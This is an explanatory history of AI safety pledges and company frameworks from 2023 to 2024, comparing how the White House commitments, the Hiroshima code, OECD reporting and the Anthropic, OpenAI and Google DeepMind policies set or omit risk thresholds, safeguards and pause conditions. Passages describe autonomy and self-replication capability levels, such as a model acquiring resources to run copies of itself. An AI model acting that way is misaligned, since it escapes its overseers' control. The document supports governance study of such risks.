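# How intolerable-risk thresholds entered AI safety pledges, 2023 to 2024

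## What a risk threshold is and which pledges are compared

In AI safety policy, a threshold is a line that a developer or government sets in advance and that requires a stated action when a model reaches it, such as adding safeguards or stopping work on the model. Most thresholds concern severe harms, such as an attacker using a model to help make a biological weapon, and frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Between July 2023 and May 2024, governments sponsored three sets of voluntary promises about such harms. The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code, both from 2023, focus on testing and reporting. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to define intolerable risks, the severe risks that they would not accept unless adequately mitigated.

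### The pledges

The White House commitments are eight voluntary promises that the US government announced on 21 July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the official fact sheet, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the seven original signatories. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). According to the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intend to keep the promises until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force.

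The Hiroshima code is a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, issued it on 30 October 2023 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is "voluntary guidance", open to universities, civil society groups and public bodies as well as companies, and has no list of signatories. The closest equivalent is the set of organisations that report on their conduct to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. There were 25 of these by 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group.

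The UK and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments, which are also voluntary, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

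### The parts of a working threshold

A threshold needs four parts to constrain anyone: a quantity or capability to assess, a limit on it, a way to tell whether the model has reached that limit, and an action that must follow if it has. A lift has all four. The quantity is the weight of the passengers, the limit might be 600 kilograms, a sensor under the floor measures the load, and the lift does not move if the load is above the limit. Without the limit, the sensor would still produce a number, but nobody could tell whether it was too high. Without the required action, the lift could detect an overload and still move.

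Some AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are their policies on severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes roughly what these frameworks contain. They identify capabilities that could enable severe harm, evaluations of whether a model is approaching them, and safeguards that the developer must then apply. They also set conditions for halting development and deployment if the safeguards fall short. METR treats the capability and its limit as one item and divides the required action into two levels, safeguards and a halt.

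A promise to test a model provides at most a way to tell whether the model has crossed a risk limit. In the White House commitments, the companies promise red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and they promise to publish results. Suppose the testers report that a model correctly answers 70% of a set of expert questions about handling viruses. That score is neither a pass nor a fail without a limit, and if no action is required, the company can publish it and release the model the same afternoon without breaking its promise. A test designed before anyone has proposed a limit may also turn out to measure the wrong thing.

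A model's danger is also much harder to measure than passengers' weight. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Biological testing does not yet meet that standard. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, a single evaluation is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum recommends combining benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), red-teaming by biosafety experts, and uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without a model's help, but it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

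When evidence is ambiguous, the company that wants to release the model is usually the one interpreting it. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. It also recommends that outsiders be able to verify the result.

### Risk, capability and compute

In this literature, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and a risk threshold is a threshold stated in those terms. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give a template: the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled than the alternatives because risk is what people actually want to limit. Other industries already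 use such thresholds, and they cite a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year from nuclear safety in the UK.

The likelihood of a severe attack carried out with an AI model's help is hard to estimate. Such an attack would be rare and novel, so there is no long record of accidents from which to calculate a rate. Raman and colleagues observe that estimates for events of this kind rely on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad plausible range, when the developer needs a specific threshold.

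A capability threshold is stated as something a model can do. In the company frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum reviewed, the biological thresholds were slight variations on one idea: whether the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Testers can set a model tasks that bear on this question today, without forecasting how many terrorists there will be next year, which goes a long way to explain why developers prefer capability thresholds. (The Forum treats "outcome-based" thresholds as a separate type. These start from a defined attack scenario, and testers then ask how much the model would contribute to it.)

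Capability thresholds are a poor measure of how close a model's abilities come to causing harm. A would-be attacker with excellent instructions still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials, and the Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough. The thresholds also use words like "significant", "meaningful" and "material", which leave the developer to judge how much help is too much. Even a developer that has thought hard about the question may not be able to say where its threshold lies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) criticises Anthropic for not explaining how it defined certain thresholds. Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities of concern, which it shared only with selected organisations.

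A compute threshold sets a level of computing power used to train a model. It is useful because a developer can roughly estimate how much computation a training run will use before the run starts, when there is no model to test. US Executive Order 14110, which the government rescinded in January 2025, and the EU's AI Act both used compute to pick out models for closer oversight. But compute is a crude measure of danger. More computation does not always mean more risk, and Raman and colleagues point out that intolerable risks do not necessarily require large training runs, since others can cheaply modify a model whose weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) are public. They also object that there is no standard method for measuring compute, whereas the Forum calls the measurement relatively straightforward. The disagreement would matter mainly for models close to the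 threshold, since a rough count is enough to decide which models need a careful look.

### Mitigation, residual risk and a worked example

A mitigation is a measure that lowers risk, such as a system that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, restricted access, or protection against theft of the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigations are in place. A model's risk can therefore be above a threshold before mitigation and below it afterwards, so whether the model meets the threshold can depend on which of the two levels the developer uses. Under the Seoul commitments, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the residual risk has to stay below the threshold.

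The following case is hypothetical, and so are all its numbers. A developer estimates that releasing a new model would add 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Its limit for added risk is 1 in 10,000. Without safeguards the model is over the line. The developer then estimates that its safeguards would remove 75% of the addition:

residual risk = 2 in 10,000 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5 in 10,000

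The residual risk is half the threshold, so the developer may release the model. Removing 50% of the original risk would have brought it exactly to the threshold. Had the safeguards removed only 40%, the residual risk would have been 1.2 in 10,000. A developer with a halting commitment, a promise not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations cannot keep its risk below the threshold, would then have had to find better safeguards or stop.

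The 2 in 10,000 is an absolute increase, the measure Koessler and colleagues use. If the yearly chance of an attack without the model were 10 in 10,000, the model would raise it by 20%, and if it were 0.5 in 10,000, the model would raise it by 400%. The added danger to the public is the same in both cases.

If the developer's best guess is too low and the unmitigated addition is really 5 in 10,000, the same safeguards would leave 1.25 in 10,000, which is over the limit. A single best guess hides this possibility. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer might instead compare the upper end of its range of estimates with the threshold. If the range for the residual risk ran from 0.1 to 2 in 10,000, the model would pass on the best guess of 0.5 but fail on the upper end. They also doubt figures like the 75%, because users can often get around a model's refusals with prompts or remove them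 with further training, and they argue that some thresholds should ignore mitigations altogether. Under such a threshold, the developer would compare the unmitigated 2 in 10,000 with the limit of 1 in 10,000 and could not release the model.

Limiting only "added" risk creates another problem. Suppose the developer measures each new model against its predecessor, and each of six successive releases adds 0.5 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Every release is within the limit, but if the additions accumulate, the yearly chance has risen by 3 in 10,000, three times the limit for any one model. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and object in particular to using existing models as the only baseline.

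The same case can be put as a capability threshold. The developer promises not to release a model that can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, unless strong safeguards are in place. Koessler and colleagues describe how a developer can derive such a threshold from a risk threshold. In the hypothetical case, the 2 in 10,000 could have come from two estimates: a serious attempt at an attack once every five years, or 0.2 a year, and a rise of 0.1 percentage points in each attempt's chance of success because of the model. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.001 gives 0.0002. Dividing the limit of 0.0001 by 0.2 gives 0.0005, so before safeguards the developer could accept a rise of 0.05 percentage points. It then looks for test results that would indicate about that much help, and calls that much help "substantial". The resulting promise includes neither the risk limit nor the estimates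 used to derive it.

| Estimate | Stated as a risk threshold | Stated as a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 0.2 | Not stated |
| Help the model gives | 0.1 percentage points more chance of success per attempt | "Substantial help" to a novice |
| Added risk before safeguards | 2 in 10,000 a year | Not stated |
| Limit | 1 in 10,000 a year | Implied by the word "substantial" |
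| Effect of safeguards | 75% of the added risk removed | "Strong safeguards" |
| Residual risk | 0.5 in 10,000 a year | Not stated |

Nearly every number is gone, though the developer's decision still depends on somebody's view of each one. Raman and colleagues write that capability evaluations do not necessarily replace estimates of risk and can instead "encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways". A developer that skipped the arithmetic and chose the word "substantial" by instinct would publish the same sentence, as would one whose private limit was ten times higher. The figures in the middle column may well be poor guesses, despite being given to one decimal place. But an outside expert who thinks that attempts are more frequent, or that the safeguards stop far less than 75% of the added risk, can say so and redo the calculation.

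## What the 2023 pledges asked for instead of thresholds

The first and sixth of the eight White House commitments come closest to a threshold. Under commitment 1, companies promise internal and external red-teaming for every major public release of a new model within the commitments' scope. They promise to give "significant attention" to whether a system makes it easier to develop or acquire biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it helps people find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Testers should also examine what the system can do with tools, including controlling physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and whether it creates societal risks such as discrimination.

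The companies agreed on what to assess and on a general method, but not on how much help with a weapon would be too much or what they would do if testers found that much.

In Commitment 6, companies promise to publish a report on each significant new release. The report must include the company's safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". The word "fitness" implies that a model could be unfit, but the text sets no standard, so each company decides what an unfit model would look like, and no result obliges a company to hold a model back. Companies may also withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could also help an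 attacker, but it means outsiders are least likely to see the results that matter most for severe risks.

The introduction to the commitments says that companies have "a duty to make sure their products are safe" before release, and explains this duty as testing systems, submitting them to external testing, assessing their risks and making the results public. Although the quoted phrase alone would forbid the release of an unsafe model, a company that did all four things would have met the duty as the text explains it, whatever the tests found.

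Under commitment 3, companies agree to restrict access to the weights of unreleased models, store the weights securely and set up a programme to detect insider threats. These safeguards apply to every model in scope, whatever its test results. Only commitment 8 addresses whether to deploy frontier models, and in it companies agree to develop and deploy them to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

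### The scope line

One line in the White House text looks like a threshold. Promises that refer to specific models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

Like a compute threshold, this line determines which models a company has to test and report on, and a model above it may be harmless. A general model slightly more powerful than GPT-4 would be in scope even if it had no dangerous skills, while a narrower model that was good at designing toxins would be out of scope if it was less powerful overall. Models already on sale in July 2023 were also out of scope.

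The line is also unclear. The text contains no method for comparing the overall power of two models, and it is not obvious whether "current" refers to July 2023 or to the date of each release. If it refers to the release date, the pledge would not require a company to red-team a model slightly weaker than its best competitor's, no matter how much more powerful than GPT-4 both models were.

Eight more companies took on the commitments in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House announcement of this second round sets no limit on risk either. For example, the companies agreed that model weights should be released only when intended and "when security risks are considered", which allows a company to consider a risk and then accept it.

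### The Hiroshima code's undefined limit

Action 1 of the Hiroshima code is similar to commitment 1 and repeats some of its wording. The G7 added several risks: nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Under Action 1, organisations should test systems at several points in their life cycle, especially before deployment. Unlike the White House commitments, Action 1 also states that testing and mitigation should ensure systems "do not pose unreasonable risks".

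The preamble has stronger wording. The copy hosted by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or promote criminal misuse. The same sentence also covers systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", and calls all of this "not acceptable".

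The 2023 pledges therefore did set some limits. The Hiroshima code prohibits both developing and deploying systems that pose a "substantial" risk. But it does not define how large a risk must be to count as substantial, provide a test for whether a system poses one, or specify who decides.

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer's model would add 2 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. One organisation might call that risk substantial and stop, while another might call it small and release the model. Both could claim to follow the code, and nobody has the authority to tell either that it is wrong.

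The key words in Action 1 and the preamble also do not quite match. Action 1's "unreasonable" suggests weighing risks against benefits, since people often think it reasonable to accept a risk for a benefit, while the preamble's "substantial" concerns only the size of the risk. A model with large risks and larger benefits might therefore satisfy Action 1 and still violate the preamble. Action 1 refers to systems after testing and mitigation, which suggests it means residual risk, but the preamble does not specify whether it means the risk before or after mitigation.

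| Part of a working threshold | White House commitments | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|
| Something to assess | A list of dangerous capabilities and societal risks | A longer list of the same kind |
| A limit | None | "Unreasonable" or "substantial" risk, with no definition |
| A way to tell | Red-teaming, with methods left to companies | Testing at several points, with methods left to organisations |
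| A required action | Publish the results | Mitigate the risks, and do not develop or deploy in unacceptable ways |

An organisation that built a model to order for a terrorist group would plainly violate the prohibition, and no one would need a threshold or a probability estimate to see that. But developers do need a threshold for a capable general-purpose model whose safeguards work most of the time, and the code gives them little help in setting one.

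Under Action 5, organisations should develop, implement and disclose policies for managing risk, which is roughly what a safety framework is. The text has a good deal about accountability, staff training and regular updates, but nothing about setting a level of risk in advance.

At least one company seems to have paid more attention to the code's actions than to its prohibition. Inflection, one of the original White House signatories, endorsed the code the day the G7 leaders issued it. Its statement, *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, welcomed the code as a way to make commitments like those of July operate globally, and listed "for the record" the actions Inflection supported. These are the code's eleven headings, none of which contains "unreasonable risks" or the preamble's prohibition.

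### Why neither text has a threshold

Neither government text explains why it sets no thresholds, but both contain relevant passages. In commitment 1, the White House text describes safety and capability evaluations as "an open area of scientific inquiry", with more work to do. Elsewhere it describes the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Similarly, in the Hiroshima code, the G7 governments call on organisations to follow its actions while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches. They add that jurisdictions may implement the actions differently.

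There is a serious scientific reason to leave out thresholds. If nobody can reliably measure how much a model helps an attacker, any limit on that help will be partly arbitrary. The White House admitted in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) that it had no way to know whether a given AI product was safe. Arati Prabhakar, who directed its Office of Science and Technology Policy, called this "a bad place to be in".

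Still, poor measurement is a better argument against choosing a number in July 2023 than against promising to choose one later. It also does not explain why the companies made no promise about what they would do if red-teaming found something alarming, since a company can commit to pausing a release while it investigates without having precise measurements. And some companies published policies with their own thresholds that autumn, when the science of evaluation had probably advanced little.

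The pledges may also have lacked thresholds because legislation was expected to follow. Companies would begin with testing, and a legislature, which has more authority to decide what the public should tolerate, would set limits later. The texts are compatible with this explanation but do not quite state it. The White House promised to work on "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", but did not mention a maximum level of risk or a condition for stopping development.

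Little is public about the negotiations. According to the White House, the President and Vice President convened the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. A later meeting, held at the companies' request, dealt with cybersecurity threats. The administration also consulted 20 other governments while developing the commitments, including the UK and Japan, which was leading the Hiroshima process. The July announcement came less than three months after the May meeting.

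None of this shows whether anyone proposed a limit, or who objected if they did. Competition may have played a part, since seven rivals had to accept one text and a common limit would have most restricted whichever company was closest to reaching it. A short timetable would also have made it easier to agree on promises that needed little further definition. Both explanations are plausible, but no participant seems to have confirmed either in public, so they deserve less weight than the reasons in the texts.

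### The complaints and the sponsors' answer

Critics noticed immediately that the White House commitments were hard to enforce. Axios reported that there seemed to be no metrics or other clear benchmarks for judging whether companies had kept their word. The White House could not give a timeline for self-reporting or outside checks. The Associated Press, in *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I. safety rules* (2023), pointed out that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

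These complaints are about compliance rather than thresholds. With a standard for compliance, the public could check whether a company had done the red-teaming it promised. The standard might specify, for instance, how many independent experts must take part and when the report is due. A company could fully meet that standard and still release a very dangerous model. It could also set a strict limit on risk and then ignore it, and without outside checks the public might never find out. The critics of July 2023 concentrated on the missing checks. The missing limit on danger got less attention in this coverage, though it would have been a problem even if every company had kept its promises.

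James Steyer, the head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, said in a statement that history suggested many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" after promising to behave responsibly and back strict rules. Some experts and smaller competitors worried about the regulation that was supposed to follow the pledges. The Associated Press reported that they feared strict rules would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which could more easily afford to comply.

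President Biden said the commitments were "real, and they're concrete", as VOA reported in *AI Firms Strike Deal With White House on Safety Guidelines* (2023). This is a fair description of some of them, since an outsider can check whether a company pays people who report flaws in its models, or whether it has published a report on a new release. It is much less fair for the commitments on dangerous capabilities, whose wording a company could satisfy with either a thorough investigation or a fairly cursory one.

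The administration's better answer was that the commitments were temporary. In September it called them "an important bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. If laws had soon set the limits and checks, the gaps in the voluntary text would have mattered only briefly. But that answer depended on later governments continuing the work, and the order that followed lasted only until January 2025.

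### How companies defined "unreasonable" for the OECD

The G7 governments had promised in the Hiroshima code to develop ways of monitoring it, and in 2024 they asked the OECD to design them. The OECD produced a questionnaire, which gave organisations an obvious opportunity to explain where they would set the risk threshold that the code had left undefined.

In the pilot version of its *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the OECD asked organisations how they "define and/or classify different types of risks (e.g., unreasonable risks)". Question 1a of the version launched in February 2025, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, uses almost the same wording. The OECD thus left the definition to each organisation. The phrase "and/or classify" also allowed an organisation to list types of risk without stating how much of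 any of them was unreasonable. Question 1c covered testing for "fitness for moving beyond the development stage", a phrase from Action 3 of the code, and again the OECD supplied no standard of fitness.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives a fairly full answer, describing two capability levels from the company's safety framework. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them before OpenAI develops it further. These are recognisably thresholds with required actions, although the word "sufficiently" leaves the final judgement to OpenAI.

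OpenAI also described a broader scheme for sorting risks by their likelihood and their potential impact on "users, the public, and OpenAI". Risks within tolerance are acceptable, some risks require mitigation, and risks above tolerance are unacceptable and require redesign, escalation or avoidance. The answer does not state the tolerance, so its definition of unacceptable risk is circular. The scheme also covers reputational and operational risks, so it is unclear how far "unacceptable" refers to danger to the public. OpenAI acknowledged that some risks are hard to quantify and that it relies on expert judgement for them.

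Anthropic answered the same question in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) with a single sentence referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its Transparency Hub, a collection of documents on its website. There Anthropic explained that it had identified capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that each corresponded to a required level of security and deployment safeguards. This is a substantive answer about which capabilities call for stronger safeguards, but it leaves open whether a model with those safeguards could still pose an "unreasonable" risk.

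Both companies answered a question about unreasonable risk by describing capability thresholds they had already written for their own policies. Neither derived those thresholds from the Hiroshima code, which provides no basis for doing so.

Comparison is harder still across all respondents. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 24 submissions, from organisations as different as developers of large models and telecommunications operators. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. A third relied heavily on links to outside documents, and several organisations marked multiple questions as "not applicable". The paper concluded that the flexible format let a wide range of organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare. It also cited interviews by University of Tokyo researchers, whose proposal to rank or score the reports had met with objections.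 In its summary of *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis of 20 submissions, the OECD called approaches to identifying and evaluating risk "as diverse as the areas of concern".

In 2026 the OECD asked about thresholds much more directly. Question 1A of its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* concerns the "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". A footnote gives the capability thresholds of the Seoul commitments as one example, and in the instructions the OECD invites organisations to describe cases in which their systems could pose "unreasonable or intolerable risk". Reporting on the older Hiroshima pledge had thus adopted the language of the Seoul commitments. A separate question covers who has the authority to approve a deployment and what evidence they must have.

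An organisation with no formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision processes instead. This allowance is reasonable for a form open to small firms that only use other companies' models, but frontier developers can use it too.

On 2 October 2026 the OECD published a second round of 31 reports, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere. The OECD does not review or verify submissions before publication, or certify that any organisation complies with the code. A company can therefore complete the questionnaire as successfully with a very high threshold for "unreasonable" risk as with a low one.

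## Where threshold language came from, September 2023 to May 2024

Anthropic, one of the original White House signatories, adopted a policy on 19 September 2023 under which it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI published a comparable policy in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. All three companies credited earlier work by ARC Evals, the research group now called METR.

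ARC Evals had tested GPT-4, Claude and Claude 2 for dangerous capabilities and concluded that the versions it tested did not have them. But nobody had settled what a developer should do if a test did find such capabilities. *Coordinated pausing*, a September 2023 Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Alaga and Schuett, called that question "underexplored".

### The ARC Evals proposal

ARC Evals published its own answer the same month, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It proposed that each developer state publicly which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protective measures, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable. A good policy would have five components:

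- Limits: the observations about a model's capabilities that would show it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue.
- Protections: the measures the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs.
- Response: what the developer will do if a model goes past the limits and protections cannot quickly catch up, including a pause.
- Accountability: how others can check that the developer is keeping its promises, and how it avoids rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

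Limits, evaluation and response between them contain the four parts of a working threshold.

ARC Evals gave the example of a model that could walk a would-be terrorist through biology protocols in detail. The developer would have to prevent users, including its own staff, from getting that help, for instance by monitoring them or by training the model to refuse very reliably. It would also need security strong enough to stop malicious actors from stealing the weights. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could prevent misuse but not theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such capabilities until its security improved.

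ARC Evals thought some capabilities would need protections far beyond anything available in 2023. A policy might commit a developer to pause indefinitely if its model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to a model that could.

ARC Evals hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry. Both groups can accept a rule that development pauses if tests find dangerous capabilities, even though they disagree about what future models will be able to do. People who expect such capabilities soon should expect a pause, while people who think the fears are overblown should expect development to continue, with testing as the only added burden.

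The argument depends on good tests, and ARC Evals added the condition "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" If a test misses a dangerous capability, people worried about AI don't get the pause they wanted, and if it constantly gives false alarms, sceptics have to accept needless pauses. ARC Evals called the science of such tests very new and did not promise that anyone could avoid both errors. The argument also doesn't settle where the limit should be.

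A developer that pauses may also fall behind. If careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, the policies might even increase total risk. ARC Evals therefore suggested that developers write an exception into their policies. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed that other developers' continued scaling posed unacceptably high risks, and if it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception, that its scaling was no longer safe, and that its own systems were among the immediate dangers.

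These conditions would make the exception embarrassing to use, but the developer would still judge for itself whether its rivals were dangerous enough and whether it had tried everything else. The exception would also be most tempting when the promise to pause mattered most, because a developer close to a dangerous capability probably has competitors close behind.

Alaga and Schuett proposed a different solution to the problem of rivals. If a developer's model fails a set of evaluations, that developer pauses and the others learn of it. They all then stop work on similar models until adequate precautions are in place. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as a serious obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors.

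They did not define the danger threshold, which they called one of the hardest parts of the scheme. The expert survey they cited did not define it either. In the survey, 93% of respondents, from a sample of 51, thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", a phrase each respondent could interpret differently.

### Anthropic's safety levels

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covers models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2, where Anthropic placed Claude 2, covers models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are not yet reliable or novel enough to add much danger.

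A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it achieves a 50% success rate on tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model.

Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level. Before training an ASL-3 model, it would need security that non-state attackers were unlikely to defeat and that states could defeat only at significant expense. Before deploying one, it would need world-class experts to attack the model and fail to extract information that significantly enables catastrophic misuse. It also promised to manage its finances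 so it could afford a pause.

Anthropic contrasted the deployment condition with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", a fair description of what it and six other companies had promised the White House in July. Its deployment measures for ASL-2 overlapped substantially with those promises, so under Anthropic's scheme the promises were roughly what a company had to do for a model that did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe.

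The policy avoided some of the problems with thresholds. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, so a dangerous release by a competitor would not make an equally dangerous release by Anthropic acceptable. It also judged a model by what it could do after further training costing less than 1% of the original training. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests would not keep it out of ASL-3, because a thief could cheaply undo that training.

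Another problem is that developers test only at intervals, so a model could pass a limit between two tests. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computation. It designed its tests to trigger early, with a "safety buffer" of about sixfold. Suppose danger begins at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 10. A model tested at 9 units would not trigger them, but the next test would come at 36 units, which is above the trigger and still well below 60. In general, a model just below the trigger can grow only fourfold before the next test, which takes it to at most two thirds of the dangerous level.

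Google DeepMind later aimed to test at every sixfold increase, with a buffer of the same size. In the same example, a model tested at 9.9 units could reach 59.4 before the next test, which leaves almost no margin. OpenAI planned to test whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and to act on forecasts as well as results. This arithmetic holds only if capability rises fairly steadily with compute, and Anthropic warned that it may not during a training run.

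If a test triggers and the safeguards are not ready, Anthropic must pause training and analyse the model. The company may then conclude that the test was too conservative, write new tests, update the policy and resume. The procedure does not specify who reaches that conclusion. The board of directors must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer reports to both bodies every quarter and makes sure that the company carries out the policy. If a model has already gone past the next level, the chief executive, the head of information security and others must meet at once to decide whether to delete its weights.

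Anthropic's exception for rivals is narrower than the one ARC Evals suggested. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor's lead would not seem to qualify, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on competitors.

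Anthropic did not define ASL-4 or any higher level, and promised only to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it". In 2023 Anthropic therefore had no agreed threshold for the most dangerous models it could imagine, though its policy barred it from training them until it had one.

### OpenAI's two limits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set separate limits for deploying a model and for developing it further. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI would score a model as low, medium, high or critical in each, once without safeguards and once with them. Both limits applied to the score with safeguards: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". OpenAI would continue to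 develop a model only if that score was "high" or below.

If a model without safeguards could help someone with one undergraduate biology course create a biological threat, it would score "high". OpenAI could keep developing the model but could not deploy it until safeguards lowered the score to "medium". OpenAI noted that releasing it only to trusted users might be a sufficient safeguard. If the model could give the same help to anyone, regardless of training, it would score "critical", and OpenAI would have to lower the score to "high" before making the model more capable. OpenAI could continue working to make it safer in the meantime.

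OpenAI could therefore keep developing a model that remained at "high", as long as it stayed inside the company. OpenAI would have to harden its security against theft by the time a model's risk, measured without safeguards, reached that level. The deployment rule does less to prevent harm that might arise inside the company.

OpenAI defined its "risk" levels by what a model can do, which makes them capability thresholds. A few are fairly concrete. A model reaches "medium" in cybersecurity, for example, if it makes attackers much more efficient at key tasks, and OpenAI's example is saving them more than half their time. Most depend on phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance". OpenAI's sample scorecard has placeholders such as "X% vs Y%" for the test results that would justify each score. OpenAI admitted that its levels were "speculative" and said it would refine them. Aleksander Mądry,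 the company's head of preparedness, told Axios, "We really need to have science," in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the decisions by default. A Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and recommends actions, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it. The board receives the documents and can reverse a decision. OpenAI also planned to have independent third parties audit the test results, either as often as the advisory group decided or when the leadership or board asked.

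### Google DeepMind's option to pause

Google DeepMind built its *Frontier Safety Framework* around Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. The framework has seven levels, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. For example, a model reaches the first autonomy level if it can acquire resources by itself and use them to run copies of itself on hardware it rents.

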